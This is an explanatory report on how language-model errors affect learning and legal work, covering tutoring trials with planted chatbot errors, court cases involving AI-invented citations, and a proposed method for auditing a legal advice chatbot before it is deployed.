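Pardos and Bhandari later joined a study in which learners saw the errors. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who worked on twelve mathematics problems. One group received no feedback. The other three received feedback from a language model, which was always right for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for the third.

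Learners improved significantly whether the feedback was always right or always wrong, and both groups gained more than learners without feedback. Those whose feedback was always wrong were more confused and spent longer on the problems. The researchers suggest that these learners improved because they noticed the errors and thought harder. This fits older research on worked examples that contain mistakes, in which students who corrected the mistakes sometimes understood the material better than students who saw only correct solutions.

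The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest a possible reason. Their participants soon learned to distrust a model that was always wrong, but a tutor that is often right is harder to dismiss. Each group had only about 63 people, though, so the difference between groups may be due to chance. A tutor that a school would consider using would also be wrong far less often, and its rare errors might be harder to notice.

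Learners who already knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback. That didn't significantly change how much they learned, perhaps because learners answered the same two questions before and after each lesson.

#### A chatbot with planted errors

A second experiment had a much more worrying result. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, could use an online textbook and search engines, and they earned a small bonus for reporting the chatbot's mistakes.

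Learners had on average about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

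When the chatbot erred, accuracy fell more for participants with less prior knowledge of statistics and for women. Non-native English speakers and people who had used chatbots less were less likely to report errors. Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew. This may be sensible for an expert, but few answers will conflict with the little a beginner knows.

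The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways. It compared wrong help with correct help, and people working without a chatbot might have scored somewhere in between. Participants answered the practice problems with the chatbot open, so they may have copied some of the wrong answers in haste and soon forgotten them. Nobody received the chatbot's wrong answers without the surrounding text, so the study can't show how much the explanations added.

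Even so, it is better evidence of how students use chatbots than the study by Steinbach and colleagues, because its participants asked their own questions and did not always receive wrong feedback.

### Doing less of the work

A chatbot can also reduce learning without making any mistakes if students let it do their exercises. The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which tested two tutors built on GPT-4 at a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand students took part (839 according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a 2026 survey of such trials).

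Students practised problems on material they had covered in class, then took an exam without AI. One group practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only the textbook and their notes.

| | Practice grades, compared with control | Exam grades, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
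| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The 17% drop may combine two kinds of harm. GPT Base's answers were sometimes wrong, and PsyPost reports that students copied flawed answers blindly, so those students may have learned something false. But even students who copied correct answers missed the practice, which would also leave them unprepared for the exam. The study emphasises the second explanation, describing GPT-4 as a "crutch".

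GPT Tutor's better exam results don't show which harm was larger, because teachers' input should have made its help more accurate than GPT Base's, and its hints also made students do more of the work. Li and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of wrong explanations, since both of their groups had a chatbot and only its errors differed.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed records from ALEKS, a commercial learning platform, and concluded that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and what they learned from them. Four of its authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The records did not come from a randomised trial, so they are weaker evidence of causation than the Turkish results.

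A more accurate model would give students fewer false ideas, but it might increase harm by tempting them to practise even less. GPT Base's errors at least gave a careful student a reason to work through the problem again. According to PsyPost, there was a large mismatch between how much students thought they had learned and how they performed, so they may not notice when they have practised too little.

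A trial could separate the two harms by giving some students full answers and others only hints, with errors planted in half of each group's material. Schools would have good reason to refuse to teach children false mathematics, which may be why the planted-error experiments used adults or online volunteers.

### A supervised tutor in British classrooms

The most encouraging classroom results come from a system in which teachers read every message before students saw it. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The schools used Eedi's mathematics platform, and Google and Eedi both stood to gain from a good result.

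When a student in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly connected them to a human tutor or to LearnLM. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each message LearnLM drafted before the student saw it. Students in the control group received a hint that Eedi had written in advance for their mistake.

| | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
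| Corrected the mistake on the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM clearly did better than the written hints. Its 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next topic is less certain, since the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The estimated probability that LearnLM was better is 93.6%. That calculation includes only students who moved on to the next topic the same day, so it does not measure what they remembered a week later.

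#### Counting LearnLM's errors

The researchers report five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or about 0.1%. In one, LearnLM misquoted a student as saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the number to 3. Tutors corrected all five before students saw them.

The true error rate could be higher. After the trial, the researchers asked the tutors to review only the 926 drafts that a tutor had edited or replaced, not the other 2,691, which had gone to students unchanged. If LearnLM made a mistake that convinced a tutor, the tutor would have approved it and it would not appear in the count. The tutors probably missed few errors, though, because they were qualified teachers reviewing school mathematics.

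LearnLM also had fewer chances to be wrong than most chatbots. Its instructions explained the misconception behind each wrong answer and directed it to ask short questions that would lead students to find their own mistakes. A question such as "What do you get if you add those two numbers?" contains no claim that could be false. A model that writes full explanations from scratch would probably make more errors.

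No student used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial supports using it with a teacher who checks each message. It provides little evidence about students using a chatbot alone at home, as many of the British students who use AI for assessed work presumably do.

#### Trials in other schools and universities

Later trials have had mixed results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students benefited from using AI designed by their instructors. This suggests that supervised tutors may also succeed with models other than Google's and outside secondary school mathematics.

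*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), which proposes a new tutor design, calls the evidence so far on language model tutors discouraging, partly because GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented harm without adding a benefit. It also cites Oreopoulos and Low's two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in daily remedial mathematics sessions at 18 middle schools.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes two experiments in which Chinese students received AI feedback or hints on their physics homework for five weeks. They did only slightly better on the final exam than students without AI, and the differences were not statistically significant. These averages can't show whether wrong explanations did any damage, because a tutor could teach a false rule on one topic and still raise the average by helping with nine others.

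### Remedies

#### Prepared solutions and teacher review

Giving a model the correct solution should reduce its mistakes, and both GPT Tutor and LearnLM worked from material that people had prepared. But the model also has to find where the student went wrong, and *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to do this even when they had the solution. A prepared answer of "2 or 3" would not have exposed the false rule about brackets, because the rule gives the same answer. To expose it, the solution would have to state why each bracket must equal zero.

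Teacher review can catch what an answer key misses, but it takes time. Pardos and Bhandari took about 38 seconds to check each of ChatGPT's algebra hints. That is little time for a fixed set of hints that thousands of students will use, but in a live conversation someone must check every message while the student waits. In the LearnLM trial, 82.4% of tutors said the most useful feature was being able to support several students at once. Sharing tutors this way makes the system affordable but leaves less time for each message. Like the recruiters with the better AI, tutors who find that most drafts are fine may start approving them with less care.

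#### Finding the mistakes

Some teachers turn models' errors into an exercise. *VArsity* (2025) describes a power engineering class in which 30 students had to find three errors in a solution by OpenAI's o1. Eleven found all three, five found two, seven found one, and seven found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%, compared with 15% in the statistics experiment. They may have done better because they knew there were errors to find, but they were also more advanced students.

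One student worked on the problem alone before looking at o1's solution and got the same wrong answer. The student knew the answer was wrong but didn't know how to proceed. Working alone first is good practice, but it does not help when the model's solution repeats the student's misconception.

*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026) tested a similar exercise in data science. Students read an incorrect solution and wrote a hint to help its author. Without AI, about 45% of the hints identified none of the mistakes. The share fell to 25% when students saw a hint from GPT first, and to 12.5% when they wrote their own hint, then saw GPT's and revised theirs. Writing first seems to preserve the practice that students lose when a chatbot answers immediately. The exercise tested whether students could find mistakes with AI help, so the results are only indirect evidence that they would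 notice a mistake in the AI's own explanation.

#### Warnings and shorter answers

In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) tested a warning with 252 seventh-grade students in Tokyo. A cartoon fox gave hints on simultaneous equations, all of them correct. Some students read that the fox could make mistakes, while the others read only that they should pay attention to its messages.

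Students who read the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, but they made about as many errors. The extra requests are odd, because the warning gave students a reason to distrust the tutor. They may have wanted further hints to check the first one, or the warning may have made them less confident. Class cancellations kept many students from taking the final test, so the study has no result on whether the warning affected learning.

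The researchers who planted errors in the statistics chatbot have since tested two changes to how a chatbot writes. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other sources. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed, perhaps partly because some learners also stopped using correct help.

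Li suggests another remedy in Stevens News, which is to introduce chatbots only after students' first encounter with a concept, for example when they are revising for a test. This fits the finding that people with less prior knowledge lose more when the chatbot errs. But it would withhold the chatbot from the students who most want an explanation, and a teacher can't enforce it at home.

### Other subjects and longer periods

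Nearly all of these studies used mathematics or statistics, where researchers can say for certain that an explanation is wrong. The LearnLM researchers accept that their results are limited evidence about history or literature, which depend more on interpretation and argument. In those subjects, a misleading explanation may contain no false statement. For example, a model could write a good account of the causes of a war but leave out the cause most historians consider decisive, and a student who had read nothing else could not tell.

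In a trial described by the University of Wollongong, SmartTest, a chatbot for law students, sometimes gave excellent feedback and at other times gave wrong or misleading feedback under identical conditions. Two students with the same misunderstanding could therefore learn different versions of the law without knowing that their feedback had differed.

The more serious gap is the lack of long-term testing. The Turkish exam followed the practice session, and the planted-error experiments tested people during or soon after the lesson, so the results can't distinguish a misconception that a teacher corrects the next day from one that a student carries into the next course. Researchers would have to record which wrong explanations each student accepted, then test the same concepts months later with new problems on which the false idea leads to a wrong answer. For the rule about brackets, such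 a problem would be an equation with something other than zero on the right.

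## Court records of flawed arguments written with AI

Courts keep better records of mistakes than schools do. Legal arguments are in writing and usually name their sources, and the other side has a reason to attack them. When a judge finds that a lawyer has cited a nonexistent case, the judge often explains in a public decision how it happened.

### A database of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of these decisions. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, which sells legal data. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on material that AI had made up. He makes some exceptions for cases where someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed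 it. The total is not a count of penalties, because an entry may record only a warning.

Vaquill found that 885 of the US entries involve people representing themselves and 587 involve a lawyer. The other 20 or so include entries involving judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses. When people represent themselves, the first professional to read their argument is usually the opposing lawyer or the judge, so the entries involving lawyers are better evidence about professional review. There were 4 of these in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

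Invented citations are the most common type of error, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), which analysed incidents up to mid-December 2025. Misrepresented precedents, false quotations and misrepresented authorities are also frequent.

### Fourteen invented cases in a trademark dispute

In June 2025, the lawyer Steven Feldman asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark claim against his client, Affable Avenue. Judge Failla later found, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, that 14 of the 60 cases Feldman cited in his brief did not exist.

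Feldman said under oath that he had found cases through Google and then used AI to review the brief three times. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, used Paxton AI to check the citations, and then had AI check the brief again. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

Feldman thought that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Judge Failla found his account of the process incoherent and accepted only that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had never properly verified them. The case therefore does not show that three AI reviews in a row missed 14 invented cases.

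Joel MacMull represented another defendant who was also asking the court to dismiss the claim, so he was not reading the brief as an opponent. He found the errors within two days and emailed Feldman a list of at least 13 cases that did not exist and 8 real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. He also noticed that the brief had two largely duplicate introductions. When Feldman did not withdraw the brief, MacMull told the judge.

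Feldman's written apology quoted *Fahrenheit 451* and compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient libraries, but his next letter opened with an ungrammatical sentence nine lines long. The contrast led Judge Failla to check both letters more closely. She found another error in the apology, which attributed a quotation to a real decision when it came from an article about that decision. The polished writing made her more suspicious only because she could compare it with Feldman's other writing.

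In August, MacMull reported another invented case, "Himmelstein v. Comcast", in a further brief. Feldman responded with a screenshot of search results that included a real case with almost the same name. That case concerned credit reporting and did not mention the New York consumer law at issue, but someone who checked only the name might have accepted the citation.

In February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on whether its arguments were right. She relied heavily on Feldman's repeated errors and evasive answers. On 9 October, she ordered him to pay MacMull $38,877.59, as National Law Review (2026) reports. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but she cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman had limited means. At the approved rate of $575 an hour, the fees MacMull claimed work out to about 73 hours, including time spent applying for them.

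### Invented testimony in a murder appeal

Anyone with access to a legal database could have checked Feldman's citations. The errors in a New Mexico murder appeal were harder to check because many concerned what witnesses said at trial.

Defence lawyer Stephen Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to Reuters' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that the resulting brief contained testimony from four invented witnesses, two of them police officers. The brief also attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two of the state supreme court's own decisions. Some of the invented testimony could have hurt Aarons's client, because it described threats the client had supposedly made.

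Aarons admitted signing and filing the brief without verifying its facts or law. The defendant might have known that some of these witnesses never appeared at his trial, but Aarons did not tell him about the errors. In August 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court ordered Aarons to explain the false material. Internet for Lawyers' *New Mexico Attorney Disciplined for Improper 'Supervision' of Generative AI Output* credits the court with finding it, which would make the court the first reader to compare the brief with the trial record. Reuters and Bot Mutiny do not say who noticed the false material first.

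On 9 September, the court held Aarons in contempt and fined him $5,000. It also struck out the briefs in the appeal, gave the case to a public defender and referred Aarons to the disciplinary board.

Aarons told the court that he had recently taken courses on AI, according to Internet for Lawyers. *Court Especially Concerned About Hallucinations in Criminal Defense Lawyer's Filings* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) presents a court's account of a California defence lawyer who had also recently taken AI courses. He knew that AI could invent cases, but felt rushed and did not check any citations. Like the trained physicians in Pakistan, both lawyers accepted AI's mistakes despite their training.

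### Errors in judges' own orders

In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders containing errors introduced by AI. One order, by Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* reports that the order mentioned parties, allegations and quotations unrelated to the case.

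The other order, by Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey, was in a securities case. An intern had used ChatGPT for research, and the order contained quotations that did not exist. Both judges withdrew their orders after litigants pointed out the errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

Wingate told the Senate committee that drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including checks with citation tools. He and Neals both said that these orders had not gone through the usual process, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). If so, the incidents show how a draft can be issued without the usual review, but they are poor evidence that reviewers find AI's arguments convincing. The judges had an interest in this explanation, because the alternative was that their usual review had missed the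 errors.

#### A prosecutor's draft

A Georgia murder case is better evidence about review because more than one professional missed the errors. A prosecutor drafted an order for the trial judge denying Hannah Payne's request for a new trial. The state's chief justice said at a hearing that the judge's final order cited at least five cases that did not exist and included at least five more citations to cases that did not support the point (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order*, 2026).

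The prosecutor's draft had 37 pages and the judge's order had 33, but both contained the same number of citations, according to Law&Crime. Payne's appeal lawyer did not catch the errors either. He apologised and said he sometimes didn't read all the cases in his opponent's brief. The errors became public when the Georgia Supreme Court questioned the prosecutor in March 2026. Court TV's *Prosecutor apologizes for fictitious cases cited by AI in Supreme Court brief* reports that she said they were unintentional, and that the justices sanctioned her and sent the appeal back to the trial court.

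The trial judge accepted a flawed argument, but may not have been persuaded by its citations. The judge might already have decided to refuse a new trial and signed the draft with little attention to the citations. The decision may also have been right for other reasons.

### Real cases cited for the wrong point

Filings with invented cases often misuse real ones as well.

| Document | Cited cases that did not exist | Real cases misquoted or misused |
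|---|---|---|
| Feldman's first brief, as MacMull counted | At least 13 | 8 |
| Order refusing Payne a new trial | At least 5 | At least 5 |
| California defence lawyer's filing | 1 | 3 |

In these three documents, misused real cases were nearly as common as invented ones. The documents are not a representative sample, and each came to a court's attention partly because it cited something that did not exist. Finding one invented case gives a reader good reason to check the other citations, a reason that is missing when a brief misuses only real cases.

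Judges sometimes catch citations to real cases that don't support the argument being made. One party cited a real case to show that courts excuse people without lawyers who misunderstand local procedure. In a decision published by New York State Courts, the judge pointed out that every party in the cited case was a company.

#### Corrections that hide the error

Attempts to correct an invented citation can make the underlying error harder to find. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025) describes a lawyer in New Mexico who bought a brief from a freelance lawyer and filed it without reading the cases. When the court asked about citations that nobody could locate, he supplied "corrected" ones, which he later explained were the real cases he thought came closest to the invented ones. If the court had accepted them, the argument would have had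 real citations, but the court would have had no reason to think it was based on those cases.

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers before an Oregon court deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill.

#### Wrong inferences

A conclusion that does not follow from accurately cited law is harder still to trace to AI. The orders withdrawn in 2025 nearly provide an example. UNC School of Government's *News Roundup* lists "fundamentally flawed legal 'interpretation'" among their errors, alongside false quotations and testimony from people who did not exist. But the orders looked like the work of AI because of the false quotations and testimony, which were more obvious errors.

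If a lawyer filed the argument from the limitation example, the other side would point out the false premise and the judge would reject the argument. Lawyers make losing arguments every day, so nobody would need to ask whether a model had written this one. The mistake would probably never enter Charlotin's database, even though the court had found it.

### Errors that never reach the database

An error enters the database only if someone notices it, a court discusses it as a product of AI, and Charlotin finds the decision. Convincing errors are less likely to be noticed. The following table uses invented numbers to show how this selection can distort a comparison between types of error.

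| | Filings with invented cases | Filings that only misread real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Filings with the error | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Someone notices | 400 (40%) | 120 (4%) |
| Decision enters the database (25% of those noticed) | 100 | 30 |

Misread cases are three times as common as invented cases in this example, but invented cases make up more than three-quarters of the database. The ranking of error types therefore reflects how often courts discover and discuss each one. It may be a poor guide to which errors are most common in filings, and an even poorer guide to which ones decide cases.

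In NPR's *A recent high-profile case of AI hallucination serves as a stark warning* (2025), Charlotin says he suspects that there are "many, many, many more" cases than he has found, because courts and parties would rather avoid the embarrassment. The Volokh Conspiracy also describes the known decisions as a small part of the total. Most American court decisions come from state trial courts and do not appear on Westlaw, a large legal database. Neither source estimates how many cases are missing.

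#### Why the count is rising

The database had 206 cases in July 2025, according to NPR, so it grew more than tenfold in fifteen months. More lawyers and litigants have probably used AI in that time, and readers may also have become better at recognising its mistakes. If three times as many filings used AI, readers noticed twice the share of errors, and 1.8 times the share of noticed errors reached the database, the count would rise almost elevenfold with no change in how often AI made mistakes. As in the accepted-errors example, the count could rise even while AI became more reliable.

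Failla wrote in her October decision that courts depend on lawyers to report their opponents' faulty citations, according to National Law Review. Paying MacMull for this work could encourage others to do it. But courts do not always award such payments. A California defence lawyer asked for $23,000 for the time he spent uncovering errors in a prosecutor's filing, and an appeal court twice refused to impose sanctions, according to ABA Journal.

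The size of a penalty is also a poor guide to how serious an error was, because courts punish lawyers for how they respond once an error is found. Vaquill notes that in *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeal court imposed a $2,500 penalty and said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

The database also cannot show which AI tools make the most mistakes. Most entries involving lawyers do not identify the tool. Courts name ChatGPT most often, but it may also be the tool lawyers use most. At least 30 entries name a product sold to lawyers, so the problem extends beyond general chatbots, as the benchmark tests of legal research tools also showed.

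### The defence that people cite badly too

Some lawyers accused of filing AI's mistakes reply that people have always made citation errors. In California, a district attorney's office told an appeal court that its "errored citations" were to real cases and were "scrivener's errors" (slips in writing), according to Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief*. The court denied the request for sanctions without explanation, so it did not settle whether AI or a person made the errors.

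The defence is plausible for some kinds of error. A tired lawyer can copy the wrong page number, misremember what a case decided, or tidy up a quotation until it no longer matches the original. The California defence lawyer said he had changed a supposed quotation from a real case "to incorporate broader principles". This is a poor excuse, but a lawyer could make that mistake without AI.

The defence is much weaker for an invented case with a plausible name, court and date. Feldman said that his "Himmelstein" citation was a clerical error and that he had meant to cite a real Himmelstein case. But a clerical error is unlikely to change the opposing party from a legal publisher to Comcast and also produce two wrong references. Failla concluded that AI had produced the citation.

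None of these lawyers gave a figure for how often people make such errors without AI. In the trial with law students, work done without AI apparently also contained some invented material, but students' errors on experimental tasks are a poor guide to how often practising lawyers invent or misread cases.

Without that figure, court records cannot show whether AI has made legal arguments worse overall. A self-represented litigant who cites an invented case might have made a different bad argument without AI, and court decisions don't record the mistakes that AI helped lawyers avoid.

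Researchers could measure the difference by drawing filings at random from before and after language models became common, then checking whether each cited case exists, whether any quotation from it is accurate, and whether it supports the point. To catch wrong inferences, experienced lawyers would also need to judge the arguments without knowing when they were written. This would be slow, since Feldman's first brief alone would take 60 hours if each citation took an hour to check.

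## Auditing a system before it gives advice

Courts usually discover a flawed argument only after someone has relied on it, but an audit can find one earlier. An audit is a documented test of a system in a stated role, run by people who can report failure and using pass criteria fixed in advance. The experiments with the public and with professionals already provide most of the methods for such a test.

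Suppose a legal advice charity in England wants a chatbot to tell people whether they still have time to sue over a broken contract. The charity and its figures are invented, but a hospital or school could follow much the same procedure.

### The role, the users and the harms

The charity should start by writing down what the chatbot will do, for whom, and who will read its answers. The description should be specific enough to test, such as "tells members of the public whether a claim over a written contract is within the time limit, with no lawyer reading the answer" rather than "legal assistant". If a solicitor will approve every answer before the client sees it, the audit has to measure how often solicitors accept wrong advice.

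Next, the charity should list the ways an answer could harm someone. A client who wrongly believes there is time left may lose the claim, while one who wrongly believes the deadline has passed may give up a good claim and never find out. Someone who gets a right answer from a false rule may rely on that rule next time. For each harm, the charity should estimate roughly how serious it would be, who would suffer it and how soon anyone would notice. These estimates determine which errors count as severe.

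The charity also needs to know how clients decide now, because a chatbot that makes mistakes may still be better than guesswork. Bean and colleagues' medical trial included a comparison group who used their normal sources at home. Without that group, the trial could not have shown that the chatbots made people worse at naming relevant conditions.

### Cases with expert answers

Past enquiries make the best test cases, once the charity has permission to use them and has removed the names. They show how clients describe their problems and which facts they leave out. For some cases, a volunteer should play the client, working from a sheet of facts and revealing certain ones only if the chatbot asks. The chatbot should fail if, for example, it never asks whether the contract was a deed.

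The cases should also test whether the system still reasons correctly when the prompt changes. Testers can reword a question, add a story of hardship that has no bearing on the deadline, or have the client insist that six years run from discovery. They should use a random sample of ordinary enquiries to estimate the error rate in use, and a separate set of cases chosen for difficulty to find weaknesses.

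Two lawyers should answer each case independently before they see the chatbot's answer. They should write down the decisive premise (such as "time runs from the breach") as well as the conclusion. Otherwise, an answer that reaches the right date from a false rule will pass the audit. If the lawyers still disagree after discussing a case, the charity can't fairly mark the chatbot's answer right or wrong, but it can check whether the chatbot tells the client that the point is uncertain.

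### Grading the steps and sources

Graders should record whether the conclusion is right, where the first false step occurs, and whether the answer omits anything decisive. They should also check that each source exists, supports the claim, and is still good law. An answer that cites section 5 of the Limitation Act for a limitation period that runs from discovery should fail because the section, though real and still in force, does not support that claim.

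#### What model-based graders add

A language model can grade thousands of answers in the time a lawyer takes to grade a few. A blind grader judges the reasoning without an answer key, so it can also check answers to live enquiries, which have no key. It may detect that an answer calculates a deadline correctly but then states a different one.

Such graders are worst at catching persuasive errors, which matter most here. Models gave flawed olympiad proofs too many marks, especially when they had no reference solution, and *RAudit*'s blind auditor could do little about reasoning that was coherent but wrong. A blind grader might well approve the limitation example, because its steps follow from its false premise.

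Finding an error also doesn't ensure that the model fixes it. In *RAudit*'s causal cases, about half of the errors the auditor detected remained after the model revised its answer. The paper recommends using several judges before high-stakes deployment, which helps only if the judges make different mistakes.

To estimate how many faulty answers its grader misses, the charity needs lawyers to read some of the answers the grader didn't flag. Suppose the grader checks 1,000 answers and flags 80. Lawyers then read all 80, plus a random 100 of the remaining 920. If they find errors in 3 of those 100, the grader has probably missed about 28 faulty answers in total, although the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 78.

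### Showing advice to the intended users

Expert grading measures how much of the advice is wrong. To estimate how often people accept wrong advice, the charity has to show answers to people like its clients. It should randomly assign some participants to see only the chatbot's answers and others to see the same answers with the reasoning. Both groups need to see a mixture of right and wrong advice.

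Palod and colleagues' experiment has a useful design. Each participant answered eight questions. Four were the same for everyone, so differences between groups on those four could not come from the questions. The researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set, so the results did not depend entirely on a few hand-picked problems.

Participants should see the chatbot as clients will see it, with the charity's name on the page. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an organisation's branding may make it harder for people to judge how far to trust an answer, though few researchers have studied this. They also note that people trying to complete a task rarely consider whether a statement is true. Asking "Is this answer correct?" could therefore make participants more careful than real clients. It would be better to ask what they would do next, such as filing the claim, ringing a solicitor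 or dropping the matter. Afterwards, the charity must tell them which answers were wrong.

The chatbot's own mistakes are the best wrong answers to use, but a good chatbot makes few. If it is wrong 5% of the time, lawyers must grade about 1,000 answers to find 50 wrong ones, and if it is wrong 1% of the time, about 5,000. Planting errors takes much less work, but planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. The charity could plant most of the errors and include enough natural ones to check whether people accept both kinds equally often.

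#### Measuring reliance

Counting how often people agree with the chatbot overstates its influence, because some of them would have reached the same answer alone. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that deal with this. The switch fraction is how often people change their initial answer to match the advice. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

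If a client first values a claim at £10,000, the chatbot suggests £20,000, and the client then revises the estimate to £16,000, the weight is 0.6. Both measures require people to answer before they see any advice. Answering first may make them think harder than clients who go straight to the chatbot, so the charity should also test a group that does not answer first.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that older measures work poorly for conversations. A client may ask several questions, accept part of an answer, and reject a recommendation while still believing the false rule behind it. The researchers propose planting errors in controlled studies, comparing how often people rely on answers with how often the answers are correct, and recording whether people check. For documents written with a model, they suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version.

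They would also judge reliance by its outcome, days or weeks later if necessary. They define over-reliance as following the model and not achieving what one wanted. This definition helps with questions that have no agreed answer, but it is too harsh when good advice fails by chance. It would count a patient who followed a sound recommendation and had bad luck as over-reliant.

Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring scepticism, verification and reliance separately, and distinguishing attempts to verify an answer from successful verification. The client who looks up section 5 and finds the six years confirmed has tried to verify the advice and failed. If the charity recorded only the client's final decision, it might conclude that the client needed a reminder to check, when the client needed an explanation of "accrued".

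Customer satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people were more satisfied with a language model's search results than with ordinary search even when their decisions were less accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose each group in the charity's test makes 200 judgements of wrong advice and 200 of right advice, with these invented results:

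| | Answer alone | Answer with reasoning | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Acceptance of right advice | 70% | 78% | +8 |
| Discrimination (points) | 30 | 26 | −4 |

The reasoning persuades people to accept more advice of both kinds, and makes them slightly worse at telling the two apart. The approximate 95% interval for a change between two groups of n judgements each is

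(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For wrong advice, p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.52 and n is 200, so the difference is 12 percentage points plus or minus 9.7, or about 2 to 22. For right advice, the interval runs from about −1 to 17, so the apparent benefit could be due to chance.

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent. But a trusting person tends to accept most of the answers they see, so eight judgements from one person contain less information than eight from different people. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between two judgements by the same person is ρ, the interval widens by a factor of √[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With 25 people making eight judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.3. The interval for wrong advice then runs from about −1 to 25, so the charity could no longer rule out that the reasoning had no effect. Recruiting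 more people and showing each one fewer answers would reduce this widening.

#### Weighing the two changes

The test used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but in real use the chatbot is wrong only 5% of the time. In 1,000 real cases, showing the reasoning would lead people to accept 76 more right answers (8% of 950) and 6 more wrong ones (12% of 50).

Showing the reasoning does more harm than good if the harm from accepting a wrong answer is more than about 13 times (76 ÷ 6) the benefit of accepting a right one.

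Suppose a client who accepts correct advice saves £150 on a solicitor, and one who accepts wrong advice loses £3,000 on average. Showing the reasoning then saves clients £11,400 and costs them £18,000. If the average loss were £1,500, it would cost them £9,000, less than it saves them, so the charity should show the reasoning.

The estimate is very uncertain. Even if the 8-point gain on right advice were exact, the interval for wrong advice would put the break-even ratio between about 7 and 66. The ratio also depends on the chatbot's accuracy, and would be only about 2.7 at an error rate of 20%. The case for showing a model's reasoning is therefore stronger when the model is more accurate, provided people respond to the reasoning as they did in the test.

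The charity could also look for a better format, such as one that states the key premise and tells clients how to confirm it. A school could not solve the problem by hiding the reasoning, because students need to learn it.

### Pass criteria

After seeing the results, supporters of the chatbot could point to the 76 extra right answers, and opponents could point to the 12-point rise in accepted errors. The charity should therefore decide what counts as a pass before it collects any data and give a dated copy of the criteria to someone outside the project.

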